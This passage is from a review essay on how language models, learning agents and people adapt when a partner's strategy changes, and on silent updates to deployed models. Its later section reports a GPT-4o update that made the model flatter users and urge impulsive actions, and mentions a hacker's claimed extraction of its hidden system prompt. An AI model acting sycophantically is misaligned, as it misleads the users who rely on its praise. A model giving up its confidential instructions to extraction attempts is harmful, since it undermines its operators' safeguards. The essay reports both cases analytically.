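The reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer, were more sensitive to their partners on average. But the difference between partners was 0.53 for Qwen3-8B and only 0.02 for Olmo-3-7B-Think. Among the instruction-tuned models, Llama-3.1-8B cooperated more often after a betrayal than after mutual cooperation.

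Jung and colleagues call the instruction-tuned models' behavior "passive compliance" and regard it as a weakness. It would be a weakness against a partner that looks for players to exploit. But against a fixed extortioner, always cooperating is the best response, even though it scores zero on both measures. The reasoning models often ended up in mutual defection with extortioners and earned little. The measures therefore show how strongly a model reciprocates, not how well it responds to its partner.

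Qwen3-8B often defected because it compared only the expected payoffs for the current round, which always favour defection. A reminder that the choice with the highest immediate payoff may not bring the highest total raised the difference in its behaviour between partners from 0.53 to 0.80. The paper's summary table appears to compare 0.80 with the average of 0.29 for all three reasoning models, which would make the effect look almost twice as large. The reminder did not make an instruction-tuned model more sensitive to its partners.

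An agent may know something about a replacement partner's past. Jung and colleagues tested whether models used such information in single-round games with strangers, each of whom had a public reputation score and a short record of earlier moves. Reasoning models cooperated 53 percentage points more often with high-reputation strangers than with low-reputation ones, and instruction-tuned models 37 points more often. So even the models that barely distinguished generous partners from extortioners during play could use a direct statement about a partner's record.

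Gao and Raffo (2026), in *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, had five small open models play 100 rounds with a fixed partner and 100 with partners that changed from round to round. In an earlier laboratory experiment, which they used for comparison, people cooperated in 56.1% of rounds with a fixed partner and 28.5% with changing ones. Most of the models showed no comparable drop. Qwen 2.5 7B always cooperated, Gemma 7B's rate fell only from 93% to 88%, and Phi Mini's rose from 28% to 50%.

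However, the two conditions differed in more than the partner's identity. With changing partners, the model was playing an agent without memory and had no record of what any particular partner had done. The partners' behavior may also have given some models no reason to change. Qwen earned exactly 300 points in each condition, the total for 100 rounds of mutual cooperation, so its partners never defected. The prompt also described the model as a human with limited ability to work out the best strategy, so the results may partly reflect how each model plays that role.

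### A group game with fixed partners

Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, tested five commercially available models in a game for six players. Each player starts with 40 units and chooses in each of ten rounds whether to put 0, 2 or 4 of them into a shared pool. If the pool holds less than 120 units at the end, a catastrophe may destroy everything the players have kept, with a probability that the researchers varied. An equal share of the 120 units is 20 per player, or 2 per round.

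In 1,000 of the 3,950 games, one model played with five scripted partners. The models played optimally in only 186 of these games, and in all 186 the best choice was the equal share, which most of the models tended to contribute anyway. But an agent that doesn't know its partners has to spend some rounds learning how they behave, so even a good agent would often fall short of optimal play.

The later rounds are better evidence. If all five partners contribute nothing, the target is out of reach after six or seven rounds, whatever the model does. If all five contribute 4 units every time, the pool reaches the target after five or six rounds. Anything the model contributes after that is wasted. The models wasted the following amounts per game:

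| Model | Units wasted when partners always give 0 | Units wasted when partners always give 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 8.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 11.1 | 16.2 |

Three models almost stopped contributing once the outcome was certain, and two kept contributing. The prompt did not include the running total, so some of the wasted contributions may come from arithmetic errors.

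The paper's title is somewhat stronger than these results support. With partners that always contributed the same amount, partner type explained 69% to 92% of the variation in four of the models' contributions. Those models adjusted to their partners, though rarely in the way that would have earned them the most, and they barely adjusted to the probability of a catastrophe.

In the same study, six copies of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite reached the target in every game they played together, but when Qwen3-235B replaced one of them, the group reached it in only 11 of 30 games. Qwen3-235B tended to contribute its share for nine rounds and nothing in the tenth, when the others had no time left to respond, so faster detection would not have helped them. Groups of Claude Haiku 4.5 contributed a little more than necessary, and this surplus could cover the same partner's shortfall.

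### Noticing a change, stating it and acting on it

A model that keeps playing the same way after its partner changes may have failed to detect the change, or may have detected it and chosen a poor response. Researchers can't tell which happened from the model's moves alone, so some also ask the model for its assessment or examine its internal signals.

Huynh and colleagues asked the language models in their study which of two strategies would earn more at a given risk of catastrophe. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-5.6 Luna mostly answered correctly and changed their answers as the risk changed, but they contributed nearly the same amounts at low and high risk. These models could recognize a change without adapting to it, though the change was in the risk rather than in a partner's policy.

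Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, measured what three open models had learned about a partner before choosing a move. In their two-action games, the partner chose at random with fixed odds. They trained a linear probe, a simple statistical tool, to estimate those odds from the model's internal signals, and also asked the model directly. The probe was more accurate than the model's own answers in four of five comparisons across three kinds of game. In the two-action games, the best response to the probe's estimate would have earned more than the model's actual play about 95% of the time.

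A probe can find information that the model never uses. Here, a similar tool applied directly to the list of past moves did nearly as well, because the partner's odds are close to a simple frequency. But the models also played worse than the best response to their own stated odds, so the evidence for a gap between belief and action doesn't depend on the probe. The prompt called for only the letter of the chosen action, and the models might do better if they could reason in writing first.

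The probe results also suggest that models may react slowly late in a game. If a partner is one of two known types, a given move should, under Bayes' rule, shift the log odds between them by the same amount in every round. The models' internal estimates shifted by about the right amount early on and by too little later. By round 10, the correlation between their updates and the correct ones had fallen to less than half its initial value. Sobotka and colleagues did not test partners that switch types, but if the same thing happens with them, models would take longer to detect a late switch than an early one, even apart from the extra evidence they would have to overturn.

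Das and Dube studied a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons in writing, in 250 prisoner's dilemma games of 30 rounds each. Each partner followed one of five fixed strategies. The researchers cut the model's reasoning off after each sentence and measured which partner type and which move it favoured. Its belief about the partner usually settled before its choice of move. The belief typically settled 29% of the way through the reasoning against a constant defector and 88% of the way through against tit-for-tat. The choice of move typically settled at 98%.

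More reasoning did not always help. In 94.6% of the rounds in which the model misidentified a tit-for-tat partner, it had favoured the right type earlier in the same reasoning. As games went on, it expressed less doubt, whether or not it was right, and it rarely recovered from an early mistake. It increasingly mistook tit-for-tat for a constant defector as mutual defections accumulated.

Part of this failure is the shadowing problem that BPR+ had to handle, because the ten rounds the model saw could all be mutual defections. For the same reason, the model would probably miss a partner's switch from constant defection to tit-for-tat.

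*Beyond Successful Play* (Xie, Zhao and Wilson, 2026) tested a stronger model, GPT-5.4, against opponents that adapt. In its version of hide-and-seek, the seeker wins a point if both players make the same choice, and the hider wins one if their choices differ. The opponents learned from the other player's moves by known rules, so the researchers could calculate what each opponent expected at every point. In a test of 54 decisions, GPT-5.4 chose the best move 66.7% of the time when it wasn't told what the opponent expected and 96.3% of the time when it was.

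Asking GPT-5.4 to state the opponent's belief first did not reliably improve its predictions of the opponent's moves, and the beliefs it stated were less accurate than a constant guess of 50%. Its main difficulty was therefore working out what the opponent expected, whereas the models Sobotka and colleagues tested lost many points by not acting on what they had inferred. This difference may be due to the games as much as to the models, since fixed odds are much easier to infer than a learner's changing beliefs. Hide-and-seek leaves no room for cooperation, so the result shows only how well GPT-5.4 can follow a changing opponent.

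### Simulating the partner before acting

Giving a model more history does not always improve its play. In *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had two copies of Gemini-2.5-Flash negotiate a sale 20 times, with the earlier negotiations in their prompts. They tried 49 combinations of instructions, such as "cunning" or "fully rational". In most combinations, one player's average reward was about the same in the last five negotiations as in the first five.

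Their remedy is to spend more computation on each move:

1. A second copy of a language model reads the earlier negotiations, summarises the partner's strategy and then plays the partner's role.
2. The agent thinks of several different strategies and writes a possible next message for each.
3. It simulates the rest of the negotiation from each message, with the second model answering as the partner.
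4. It sends the message that led to the highest simulated reward.

When the second model is unsure how the partner would respond, it is instructed to favour the response that would be better for the agent. Like the optimism built into R-MAX#, this encourages the agent to try untested proposals, which may reveal a hidden change. The researchers report significantly better results over repeated negotiations than with the other methods they tested.

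However, the simulated partner represents the real one's average behavior so far. Suppose a seller accepted a price of 6 in ten negotiations and then refused it in the next five. A simulation based on the average would still accept that price two thirds of the time, although the seller no longer does. Liu and colleagues point out that the game-theoretic method they build on keeps ordinary regret low even if the partner changes, but this is a weak guarantee with such a partner.

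### Revising strategies while rivals revise theirs

An agent can also keep a written list of rules in its prompt and edit the list between games. When several agents do this at once, an edit may seem to work only because the others changed too. *Evolving in the Agent Jungle via History-Informed Opponent Awareness* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a method called OASE. It tests the old and new rules against the same stored versions of the rivals, with the same random events, and adopts the new rules only if the estimated gain exceeds a set margin.

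Zhang and colleagues tested OASE in auctions and in a market where firms choose how much to produce. They measured how far the agents' behavior was from equilibrium, where no firm could gain by changing only its own output. In the market, the final distance was 0.065 with OASE and 0.077 with a method that revised rules without this test. In the auctions, OASE also ended closer to equilibrium and adopted far fewer revisions.

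The margin reduces needless changes but can delay necessary ones, much like a higher threshold in a change detector. OASE draws its test rivals from a set of recent versions. After an abrupt switch, most of these versions are out of date, and until newer ones replace them, OASE may reject the revision the agent now needs.

Applying the method to cooperation would raise another difficulty, because the stored rivals do not revise their rules in response. If they are trusting, a rule that exploits them could easily pass the test, even though the real partners might then stop cooperating.

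## Laboratory experiments on people whose partner changes strategy

Singh and colleagues compared only ten people with a language model, too few to show how people usually respond when a partner changes strategy. Other laboratory studies have tested larger groups, and some also measured what participants expected, where they looked or how their brains responded. These measurements help to explain why a person keeps or drops an old strategy.

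Experimenters can make a partner change strategy in several ways. They can program a partner to switch in exactly the round they choose, but a program has no intentions, and participants may suspect this. They can pay a real person to help at some points and mislead at others. The changes of intention are then genuine, but that person decides when to change and whether to change at all. They can also record a real person's moves and replay them to later participants. Everyone then sees the same changes, but nothing the participants do can affect the partner.

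### An adviser with shifting interests

Diaconescu, Mathys and colleagues (2014), in *Inferring on the Intentions of Others by Hierarchical Bayesian Learning*, used real partners. They formed 16 pairs of young men who had never met, with one man in each pair as the player and the other as his adviser. In each of 192 rounds, the player bet on green or blue. A pie chart showed him the true odds, with the more likely colour having a 55%, 65% or 75% chance. The adviser saw a better hint, correct 80% of the time, and held up a green or a blue card, which didn't have to match the hint.

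The player gained a point for each correct bet and lost one for each wrong bet. Both men's bonuses, in Swiss francs, depended on the player's final score:

| Player's final score | Player's bonus | Adviser's bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 35 to 50 | 0 | 20 |
| 66 to 94 | 10 | 0 |
| 95 to 110 | 10 | 10 |
| Above 115 | 20 | 0 |

The adviser therefore had a reason to help until the score reached 35, and then to mislead the player so that it stayed there. If the player noticed the deception and his score passed 50, the adviser's next-best plan was to help him reach 95. Players knew that the adviser had his own incentives and that his intentions might change, but they did not know his target scores.

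Nine advisers followed this course, and their advice was correct 74% of the time. Four others helped throughout because they thought it fair for both men to earn a bonus, and their advice was correct 85% of the time. The remaining three gave unreliable advice from the start, correct 56% of the time, and were the only ones to earn the 20-franc bonus. Because the researchers controlled only the incentives, seven of the 16 players had advisers who never made the intended switch.

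Players bet correctly 73% of the time on average, which is worth about 88 points. Always betting on the larger slice of the pie chart would have been right 65% of the time and earned about 58 points, too few for a bonus. Most players therefore gained something from the advice, even though many advisers misled them for part of the game.

### How expecting change speeds up learning

To find out how the players learned, Diaconescu and colleagues fitted a model called the hierarchical Gaussian filter to their bets. The model represents a player's beliefs at three levels:

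- whether the current advice is correct;
- how helpful the adviser tends to be at the moment;
- how quickly that tendency is changing, which is the adviser's volatility.

Each belief has a mean *μ* and a precision *π*. Precision is the inverse of the variance, so it is high when the player is confident. After each round, the beliefs change according to

change in *μ*ᵢ ∝ (*π̂*ᵢ₋₁ / *π*ᵢ) × *δ*ᵢ₋₁,

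where *δ*ᵢ₋₁ is the prediction error at the level below, meaning the gap between what the player expected and what happened, and *π̂*ᵢ₋₁ is the precision of that prediction. A surprise therefore has more effect if the player is unsure of his current belief.

Charlton, Hauke and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Dynamics of Social Cognition*, write out the update for the adviser's helpfulness:

change in *μ*₂ = *δ*₁ / *π*₂, where *π*₂ = 1/(old variance + *v*) + *p*(1 − *p*).

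Here *p* is the player's estimate of the chance that the advice is correct, and *v* is the extra uncertainty that comes from expecting the adviser to change. The mean *μ*₂ is on a log-odds scale, so *p* = 1/(1 + *e*^(−*μ*₂)).

Suppose a player expects the advice to be correct 80% of the time, with a variance of 0.5, and it is wrong, giving a prediction error of −0.8. His estimate falls to 72% if he thinks the adviser is stable (*v* = 0.1). If he thinks the adviser is changeable (*v* = 2), it falls to 49%, so he treats the advice as worthless after one mistake.

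The mistake moves his belief further than he expected, so he also raises his estimate of the adviser's volatility, and his next mistake will change his belief more. While the advice keeps matching his predictions, the volatility estimate falls and he learns more slowly. The fixed-share algorithm also lets an agent adapt to change, but its sharing rate *α* stays constant, whereas in this model the learning rate changes with the volatility estimate.

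Before betting, the player combines the advice with the pie chart. He gives the advice a weight *ζ* and the chart a weight 1 − *ζ*, which produces an overall probability *b* that the advised colour will win. The chance that he follows the advice is

*b*^*β* / (*b*^*β* + (1 − *b*)^*β*),

where *β* is larger when he thinks the adviser is stable. If *b* is 65%, he follows the advice 96% of the time when *β* is 5, but only 65% of the time when *β* is 1. A player who suspects that the adviser is changing therefore learns faster and also bets less consistently.

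Diaconescu and colleagues compared 12 models, including some with a fixed learning rate and some in which players used only the chart or only the advice. They estimated a 78% chance that the full model best described a randomly chosen player, and no more than about 4% for any other model. Players gave the advice an average weight of 0.39, so they relied more on the chart.

The players differed in how quickly they adapted. In two pairs, the adviser helped for the first half of the game and then began to mislead. One player revised his beliefs promptly, while the other recognized the change but revised his much more slowly. The slower player had started with beliefs that matched the adviser's early behavior, and according to his fitted model, he expected little change. A Bayesian agent that sets no minimum probability for each of its hypotheses reacts late for much the same reason.

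The comparison included only 16 players, so it is modest evidence that people track volatility. It also leaves out models in which the player considers what the adviser expects him to do. Such reasoning could matter because a player who stopped trusting his adviser could push the score past 50 and give the adviser a reason to help again.

The same pairs also played a version in which the adviser wore a blindfold and drew his cards from decks that were correct either 80% or 20% of the time. Players could see which deck he used. They bet correctly only 64% of the time, about as often as they would have using the pie chart alone, and put less weight on the advice. Diaconescu and colleagues conclude that people rely more on advice that someone gives intentionally. But a card from a 20% deck is useful only to a player who bets against it, while most advisers who gave advice intentionally were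 correct far more often than not. Players may have trusted the cards less because they were harder to use.

### Replaying the same advice to everyone

Charlton and colleagues showed 43 people video recordings of advisers from the 2014 experiment and recorded the viewers' brain activity with scalp electrodes. The advice was mostly helpful for 34 rounds, switched often between helpful and misleading for 102 rounds, and was mostly helpful again for the last 34. Participants knew they were watching recordings.

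The best-fitting model added a drift, which pulls each person's estimate of volatility towards a personal baseline whatever the adviser does. On average, this baseline was higher than people's initial estimate, so they came to see the adviser as increasingly changeable. Brain responses about 300 milliseconds after each result suggest something similar. They differed between the first stable phase and both later phases, but not significantly between the two later phases. Charlton and colleagues suggest that people still regarded the adviser as changeable after his behaviour had stabilised.

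If so, a partner who reforms may need more than 34 rounds of steady behavior to regain a reputation for stability. But everyone went through the phases in the same order, so practice or tiredness could also explain why the first phase differed.

The recordings partly support the idea that the brain follows the model's steps in order. Activity related to errors about the advice peaked at 445 milliseconds, and activity related to errors about volatility peaked later, at 535 milliseconds. But a signal related to the precision of the volatility estimate appeared at about 320 milliseconds, although the model calculates it last.

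The replayed advice also varied more in reliability during the changeable phase, so some of what looks like learning about volatility may be learning that the adviser is inconsistent. Participants who responded to this inconsistency may not have been judging his intentions.

### An opponent that sets a trap

Terada and Yamada (2017), in *Mind-Reading and Behavior-Reading against Agents with and without Anthropomorphic Features*, had 85 students play a programmed opponent in 15 six-round games of matching pennies, in which one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. The last round of each game was worth 20 times as much as each of the others, so a player who won the first five rounds and lost the sixth finished 15 points behind.

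In the first three games, the opponent followed a simple pattern throughout, such as always playing heads or alternating heads and tails. From the fourth game on, it followed a pattern for five rounds and broke it in the sixth. Nearly everyone lost the sixth round of the fourth game. In later games, participants won the sixth round more than half the time on average, so many of them had learned to expect the change.

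The opponent appeared on screen as a laptop, a bear-like robot, a humanoid robot or a person. All four ran the same program, but participants won significantly fewer of the later sixth rounds when the opponent looked like a person. Terada and Yamada explain that people expected a human opponent to change again, and so made themselves unpredictable instead of exploiting the new pattern. This could be sensible, because exploiting the pattern helps only if the opponent is more likely than not to repeat it. But the researchers inferred this caution from the lower winning rate, and a confused participant would also have won about half the time.

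The recovery may have been quick partly because the pattern changed so little. *Deviation from Nash mixed equilibrium in repeated rock–scissors–paper reflect individual traits* (Arai, Jacob and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work by Stöttinger and colleagues, which found that people adapt more efficiently to a competitor whose new rules are structured like the old ones. In the trap, only the sixth move was new, and all the earlier choices stayed on screen. The paper also cites an experiment in which people typically needed tens of rounds to gain a visible advantage over computers with less obvious patterns.

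People also change strategy suddenly against opponents that learn. Arai and colleagues analysed 298 people who each played 300 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against a program that learned from the last two rounds. The players seemed to follow one simple rule for a few rounds and then switch abruptly to another. They did better just after a switch, because what the program had learned was out of date. On average, they still lost about 15 more rounds than they won.

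Both of these games are purely competitive, so neither can show whether people would forgive a partner or try to restore cooperation.

### Betrayal and unexpected help

Son and Yoo (2026), in *Selective observation following betrayal shapes the social inference landscape*, tested changes in both directions. Their 62 participants used a joystick to chase a fleeing on-screen target alongside a programmed character, which could herd the target towards them or try to intercept it. Before each chase, they watched a clip of about two seconds and decided whether to speed the character up or slow it down. Speeding it up helped them if it was friendly.

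However, the clip was misleading. In some blocks of about 20 trials, the character became about 0.4 less friendly during the chase than in the clip, on a scale from 0 to 1. In other blocks, it became friendlier by the same amount. Son and Yoo call these conditions betrayal and unexpected help.

After a betrayal, the 48 people in the main experiment were less willing to speed the character up than its behavior in the next clip justified. After unexpected help, they judged the character by what they saw. The size of the rewards doesn't explain this difference, because participants gained more by speeding up an unexpectedly helpful character than they lost by speeding up a betraying one.

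Participants' suspicion after betrayal, which Son and Yoo describe as a bias, was also a useful adjustment. In a betrayal block, the character would again turn out less friendly than it looked, so participants were right to discount the clip. In a help block, they should have trusted the character more than the clip suggested but didn't, so on this reading they learned from betrayal but not from unexpected help.

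Where people looked may explain part of this. About a second into a chase, participants began to look more at the character if it was betraying them, but not if it was helping. The further they looked from their own figure, the less steadily they steered and the less they earned. Those who watched the character for longer were slightly more suspicious in the next trial (correlation about 0.03). Son and Yoo also trained a neural network on the task and found that changing how it used information about the two players could reverse its sensitivity to betrayal. They did not control where people looked, so an effect of gaze on suspicion is plausible but has not been tested directly.

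People in the experiment were more responsive to betrayal than to help. However, their suspicion grew gradually as betrayals continued and disappeared immediately when the block of betrayals ended.

In a second experiment, with 14 people, the size of the betrayal rose and fell gradually over nine trials at a time. For the same amount of betrayal, participants were more suspicious while it was increasing than while it was decreasing. This fits better with people responding to whether the character's behavior was getting better or worse than with Son and Yoo's interpretation, which is that suspicion outlasts its cause. Lingering suspicion should be strongest while betrayal is decreasing, because the worst of it is recent.

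### When the relationship gets longer or shorter

Habits of cooperation can also carry over when the partner's incentives change. In *Examining Spillovers between Long and Short Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (Arechar, Kouchaki and Rand, 2018), 168 people played two sets of prisoner's dilemmas, with a new partner in each game. Two cooperators earned 4 points each, two defectors earned 1 each, and a lone defector earned 5 while the other player got nothing. In one set, each round had a 7/8 chance of leading to another, so games lasted eight rounds on average. In the other, the chance was 1/8 and most games ended after one round.

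Suppose the partner cooperates until the first defection and then always defects. In the long games, constant cooperation earns an expected 32 points and constant defection earns 12. In the short games, cooperation earns 4.6 and defection earns 5.1, so a selfish player has no reason to cooperate.

When the games became longer, cooperation rose from 18% in the last round under the old rule to 55% in the first round under the new one. When they became shorter, it fell only from 48% to 40%, then declined further over the following games. Participants who had just played long games were therefore slow to stop cooperating. But those who started the session with short games cooperated about as much in their first round, so the habit of cooperating may have come from everyday life as much as from the long games. Starting with a new partner may also have raised cooperation in both cases.

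In Arechar and colleagues' experiment, people responded more strongly to the change that favoured cooperation, the reverse of what Son and Yoo found. But the experimenters announced and explained the new rule, so participants did not have to detect the change. They also had no reason to resent a new partner for what an earlier one had done.

### Failing to notice, and choosing to forgive

As with language models, a person's moves alone rarely show whether they missed a change in their partner's strategy or noticed it and did not respond. People who noticed may have forgiven a partner who started defecting, or may not trust one who started cooperating.

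Diaconescu and colleagues asked each player eight times whether his adviser was helpful, misleading or uninformative, and the answers matched the beliefs their model had inferred from the bets. Son and Yoo made the change in friendliness so small that most participants did not notice it, yet the participants' choices still shifted. Their experiment shows how experience affects trust, but not whether people would forgive a betrayal they were aware of. In the pennies game, a large loss made the change hard to miss, but it remained uncertain whether the opponent would change again.

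Andreozzi, Ploner and Saral (2020), in *The stability of conditional cooperation*, measured expectations and willingness to cooperate separately. The 134 participants played a game for ten periods, each time with a new, anonymous partner. Each player could transfer 0, 50 or 100 tokens, and the other received three times that amount. In each period, participants predicted their partner's transfer and stated in advance how much they would transfer in response to each possible choice. The two measures can distinguish a person who has lost confidence in others but would still return a generous transfer from one who has become less willing to cooperate.

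Many participants also moved from reciprocating to unconditional defection, and hardly anyone moved the other way. Among those who at first matched whatever the partner transferred, only 30% still gave this as their most frequent answer in the last five periods. Among those who at first would have transferred nothing whatever the partner did, 77% kept to that answer. Someone who has switched to unconditional defection would not respond to a partner who starts cooperating, even after noticing the change. But every partner was a stranger, so these results show a general loss of willingness to cooperate rather than a response to one partner's change.

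None of these experiments establishes whether people respond faster to betrayal than to reform in a repeated prisoner's dilemma or a trust game. Researchers could test this directly by switching a scripted partner from cooperation to defection for some participants and from defection to cooperation for others, and asking all participants in each round what they expect the partner to do. They would also need to compare the participants with an ideal observer because, as the CUSUM calculations showed, a return to cooperation can take longer to detect than a fall of the same size. A slower response to reform therefore need not mean that people hold grudges.

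Even a well-designed test of this kind would leave out much of what makes betrayal matter. A scripted partner gains nothing by defecting and cannot apologise, and the pennies game suggests that people treat the same moves differently when they think a person is making them. The stakes were also small: a book coupon in the pennies game, bonuses of 10 or 20 francs in the adviser task, and about $19 for an hour of prisoner's dilemmas. Participants therefore lost little money whether or not they forgave an unreliable partner. They also could not switch partners, whereas people who can leave after a betrayal may never find out whether the partner would have reformed.

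## Updates to deployed AI models as changes of partner

Companies now use AI models to answer customers, write code and negotiate. The developer can change a model without changing its name.

### One name, many parts

An agent built on a language model chooses its actions using more than the model's weights. It also reads a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions that comes before the user's message. It may consult stored memories and outside tools, and a safety filter may block some of its output. A router may decide which of several models answers each request. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, therefore treat the whole arrangement as the policy to evaluate, instead of the model alone. Changing any part can change what the agent does next:

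| Part that changes | Example | Does requesting a fixed model version prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The developer trains the model further | Yes, while the developer keeps the old version available |
| System prompt | A company tells its sales agent to refuse discounts | No |
| Routing | Some requests go to a smaller model | Only if the version name also fixes the route |
| Safety filters | A filter starts blocking questions about medicines | Not necessarily |
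| Tools and memory | Someone deletes the record of past orders | No |

Behavior can change while the policy stays the same. A router that always sends long questions to a larger model follows a fixed rule. An agent that becomes less generous as its memory fills with a customer's late payments also follows a fixed rule, just as tit-for-tat remains the same policy when it retaliates. The policy changes when someone alters the routing rule or edits the memory.

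If the developer announces a new version, the agent's partners know when to stop relying on evidence about the old one. Hernandez-Leal and Kaisers's program used the expected date of a replacement in this way. A silent update changes a deployed model's behavior without notice or a new name, so partners can detect the change only from the agent's moves.

A silent update is more like a switch than a replacement in that the updated model usually still has the record of earlier dealings. It can therefore retaliate for a defection from before the update, but under a new rule. Updates also reach many agents at about the same time. If a buyer deals with ten sellers that all use the same model, all ten may become harder bargainers. The buyer then has ten times the evidence of a change, but no unaffected seller to turn to.

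### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compares the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, the models then behind ChatGPT, on the same questions. One task was to say whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime, and half of them were. Another was to count the "happy" numbers in a given range. A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of the squares of its digits eventually gives 1. In both tasks, the models were prompted to reason step by step.

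| Correct answers | GPT-4, March | GPT-4, June | GPT-3.5, March | GPT-3.5, June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prime numbers | 84.0% | 51.1% | 49.6% | 76.2% |
| Happy numbers | 83.6% | 35.2% | 30.6% | 48.2% |

Most of GPT-4's drop in accuracy on the prime numbers occurred because the June version stopped following the instruction to reason step by step, rather than because it lost mathematical ability. It gave only an answer, and the average reply shrank from 638 characters to 4. It labeled almost every number as not prime, which is right about half the time on this test. When Chen and colleagues removed the instruction, the March version scored 59.6% and the June version 51.0%, a gap of 9 points compared with 33 when the instruction was included.

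A program that relied on that instruction had lost a convention, since the same words no longer produced the same behavior. The share of GPT-4's code that ran directly also fell from 52% to 10%, a result from the same study cited in *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026). Chen and colleagues found more formatting mistakes in the June version's code. A person could correct the format and use the code, but a program that runs whatever it receives would fail.

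Chishti and colleagues misleadingly describe this drop as happening without any version change. The two versions had different dates, and OpenAI offered both to programmers, so a program that requested the March version would have kept the March behavior for as long as OpenAI offered that version.

### Two changes that users noticed

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI began to reverse the update three days later, after widespread complaints from users (VentureBeat, 2025). The model was called GPT-4o throughout, and Willison (2025), a software developer, notes that ChatGPT's version of it had already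 had five major updates.

Sycophancy makes a model's praise less informative. Suppose the old version praised 80% of good plans and 30% of bad ones, and the new version praises 95% and 90%. If half of all plans are good, a plan praised by the old version has a 73% chance of being good, while a plan praised by the new version has a 51% chance. A user who doesn't know about the update will keep trusting the praise as much as before.

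Users could see that the replies had changed but not which part of the system had caused the change. Fortune (2025) reports that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the hidden system prompt during the update and after its reversal, and to have found differences that could explain the flattery. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* announced remedies covering both training and system prompts, so the remedies do not identify the cause either.

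In a second case, the responses of Anthropic's Claude models got worse without new training or new instructions. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) attributes the decline, which lasted from August to early September 2025, to three infrastructure bugs. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reports that some requests went to the wrong servers, some replies contained odd characters or broken code, and the system chose lower-quality responses too often. According to Anthropic's status page, which Willison (2025) quotes, one bug affected a small percentage of Claude Sonnet 4 requests from August 5 to September 4, with more impact from August 29. Chishti and colleagues report that the share of misrouted requests peaked at 16%.

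Users began to complain in early August, about a month before Anthropic fixed the bugs. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) says that the faults at first looked like normal variation in performance. That is plausible, because a fault that affects only some requests is much harder to detect than one that affects all of them. Suppose that 5% of normal replies are bad, compared with 50% of replies to misrouted requests. At one false alarm per 1,000 requests, the CUSUM formula gives a detection delay of about 8 requests if every request is misrouted, and about 174 if 16% are.

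Some users suspected that Anthropic had made the models worse on purpose. Willison quotes the company's reply that it never reduces quality because of demand, time of day or server load. The cause matters to a partner deciding whether to wait or adjust. But outsiders can't easily check a company's explanation, and both companies were reporting on their own failures.

### Cooperation rates across named versions

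Neither company's report measured cooperation. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) measured it for successive named versions, among 25 models from seven developers. The models played 38 games in 51,906 trials. Ten of the games were cooperation games, including four versions of the prisoner's dilemma and three games in which players contribute to a shared pool. Most games had ten rounds, and the prompt included the number of rounds.

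The cooperation rates below are averages over all ten cooperation games and all partners, with the oldest version of each series first:

| Series | Cooperation rates |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, Mini | GPT-4o 50.3%, GPT-4.1 38.5%, GPT-5 6.3% |
| OpenAI, Nano | GPT-4.1 15.1%, GPT-5 1.5% |
| OpenAI, larger models | GPT-4.1 53.7%, GPT-5.3 23.0%, GPT-5.4 48.4% |
| Google, Flash | Gemini 2.0 8.3%, Gemini 2.5 28.5%, Gemini 3 56.8% |
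| Google, Pro | Gemini 3 56.2%, Gemini 3.1 35.7% |
| Anthropic, Sonnet | Claude 4.5 69.0%, Claude 4.6 70.9% |
| Anthropic, Opus | Claude 4.5 70.4%, Claude 4.6 71.5% |

Affonso emphasises that cooperation fell from 50.3% to 1.5% across OpenAI's models and rose from 8.3% to 56.8% across Google's. The OpenAI comparison starts with a Mini model and ends with a smaller Nano model. Among the Mini models alone, the cooperation rate still fell to an eighth of its earlier level. Affonso also warns that a company upgrading from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini would get a model that defects 33 times as often, but GPT-5 Mini defected about 1.9 times as often (94% against 50%). The figure of 33 is the ratio of GPT-4o Mini's cooperation rate to GPT-5 Nano's.

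The larger models do not show a steady trend. GPT-5.4 cooperated about as often as GPT-4.1, given the uncertainty in both figures, and Gemini 3.1 Pro cooperated less than Gemini 3 Pro. A new version can therefore cooperate much more or much less than the last one, and the developer's name doesn't reliably predict which.

Comparisons between small and large models are weaker still. The small models played one another, copies of themselves and scripted partners, while most of the larger ones played only scripted partners, once per combination. All the results also come from one style of prompt, which matters because Ye and colleagues found that formatting had an effect. Affonso planned tests with other framings but did not run them at scale.

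An update can also change behavior that matters to a partner while barely changing the average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 had nearly the same overall cooperation rate, but in the last round, when the other player can no longer retaliate, Sonnet 4.5 cooperated in 32% of games and Sonnet 4.6 in 59%. A partner used to one version might not notice anything unusual after a switch to the other until the last round.

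Larger changes may also escape notice in a short game. After a partner cooperated, GPT-4o Mini cooperated 67% of the time and GPT-5 Mini 10.5%. If a company replaced one with the other, a cooperating partner watching for exactly this change would need about ten rounds to detect it, again at one false alarm per 1,000, and most of these games last only ten rounds. If Gemini 3.1 Pro replaced Gemini 3 Pro, the rate would fall from 77.5% to 62.8%, and the partner would need about 126 rounds.

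The models were named versions that customers could choose between, and none changed during a game. The study shows how much a model's policy could change if a company upgraded it, but not how often silent updates have such effects or how the model's partners respond.

### Fixed versions and tests before adoption

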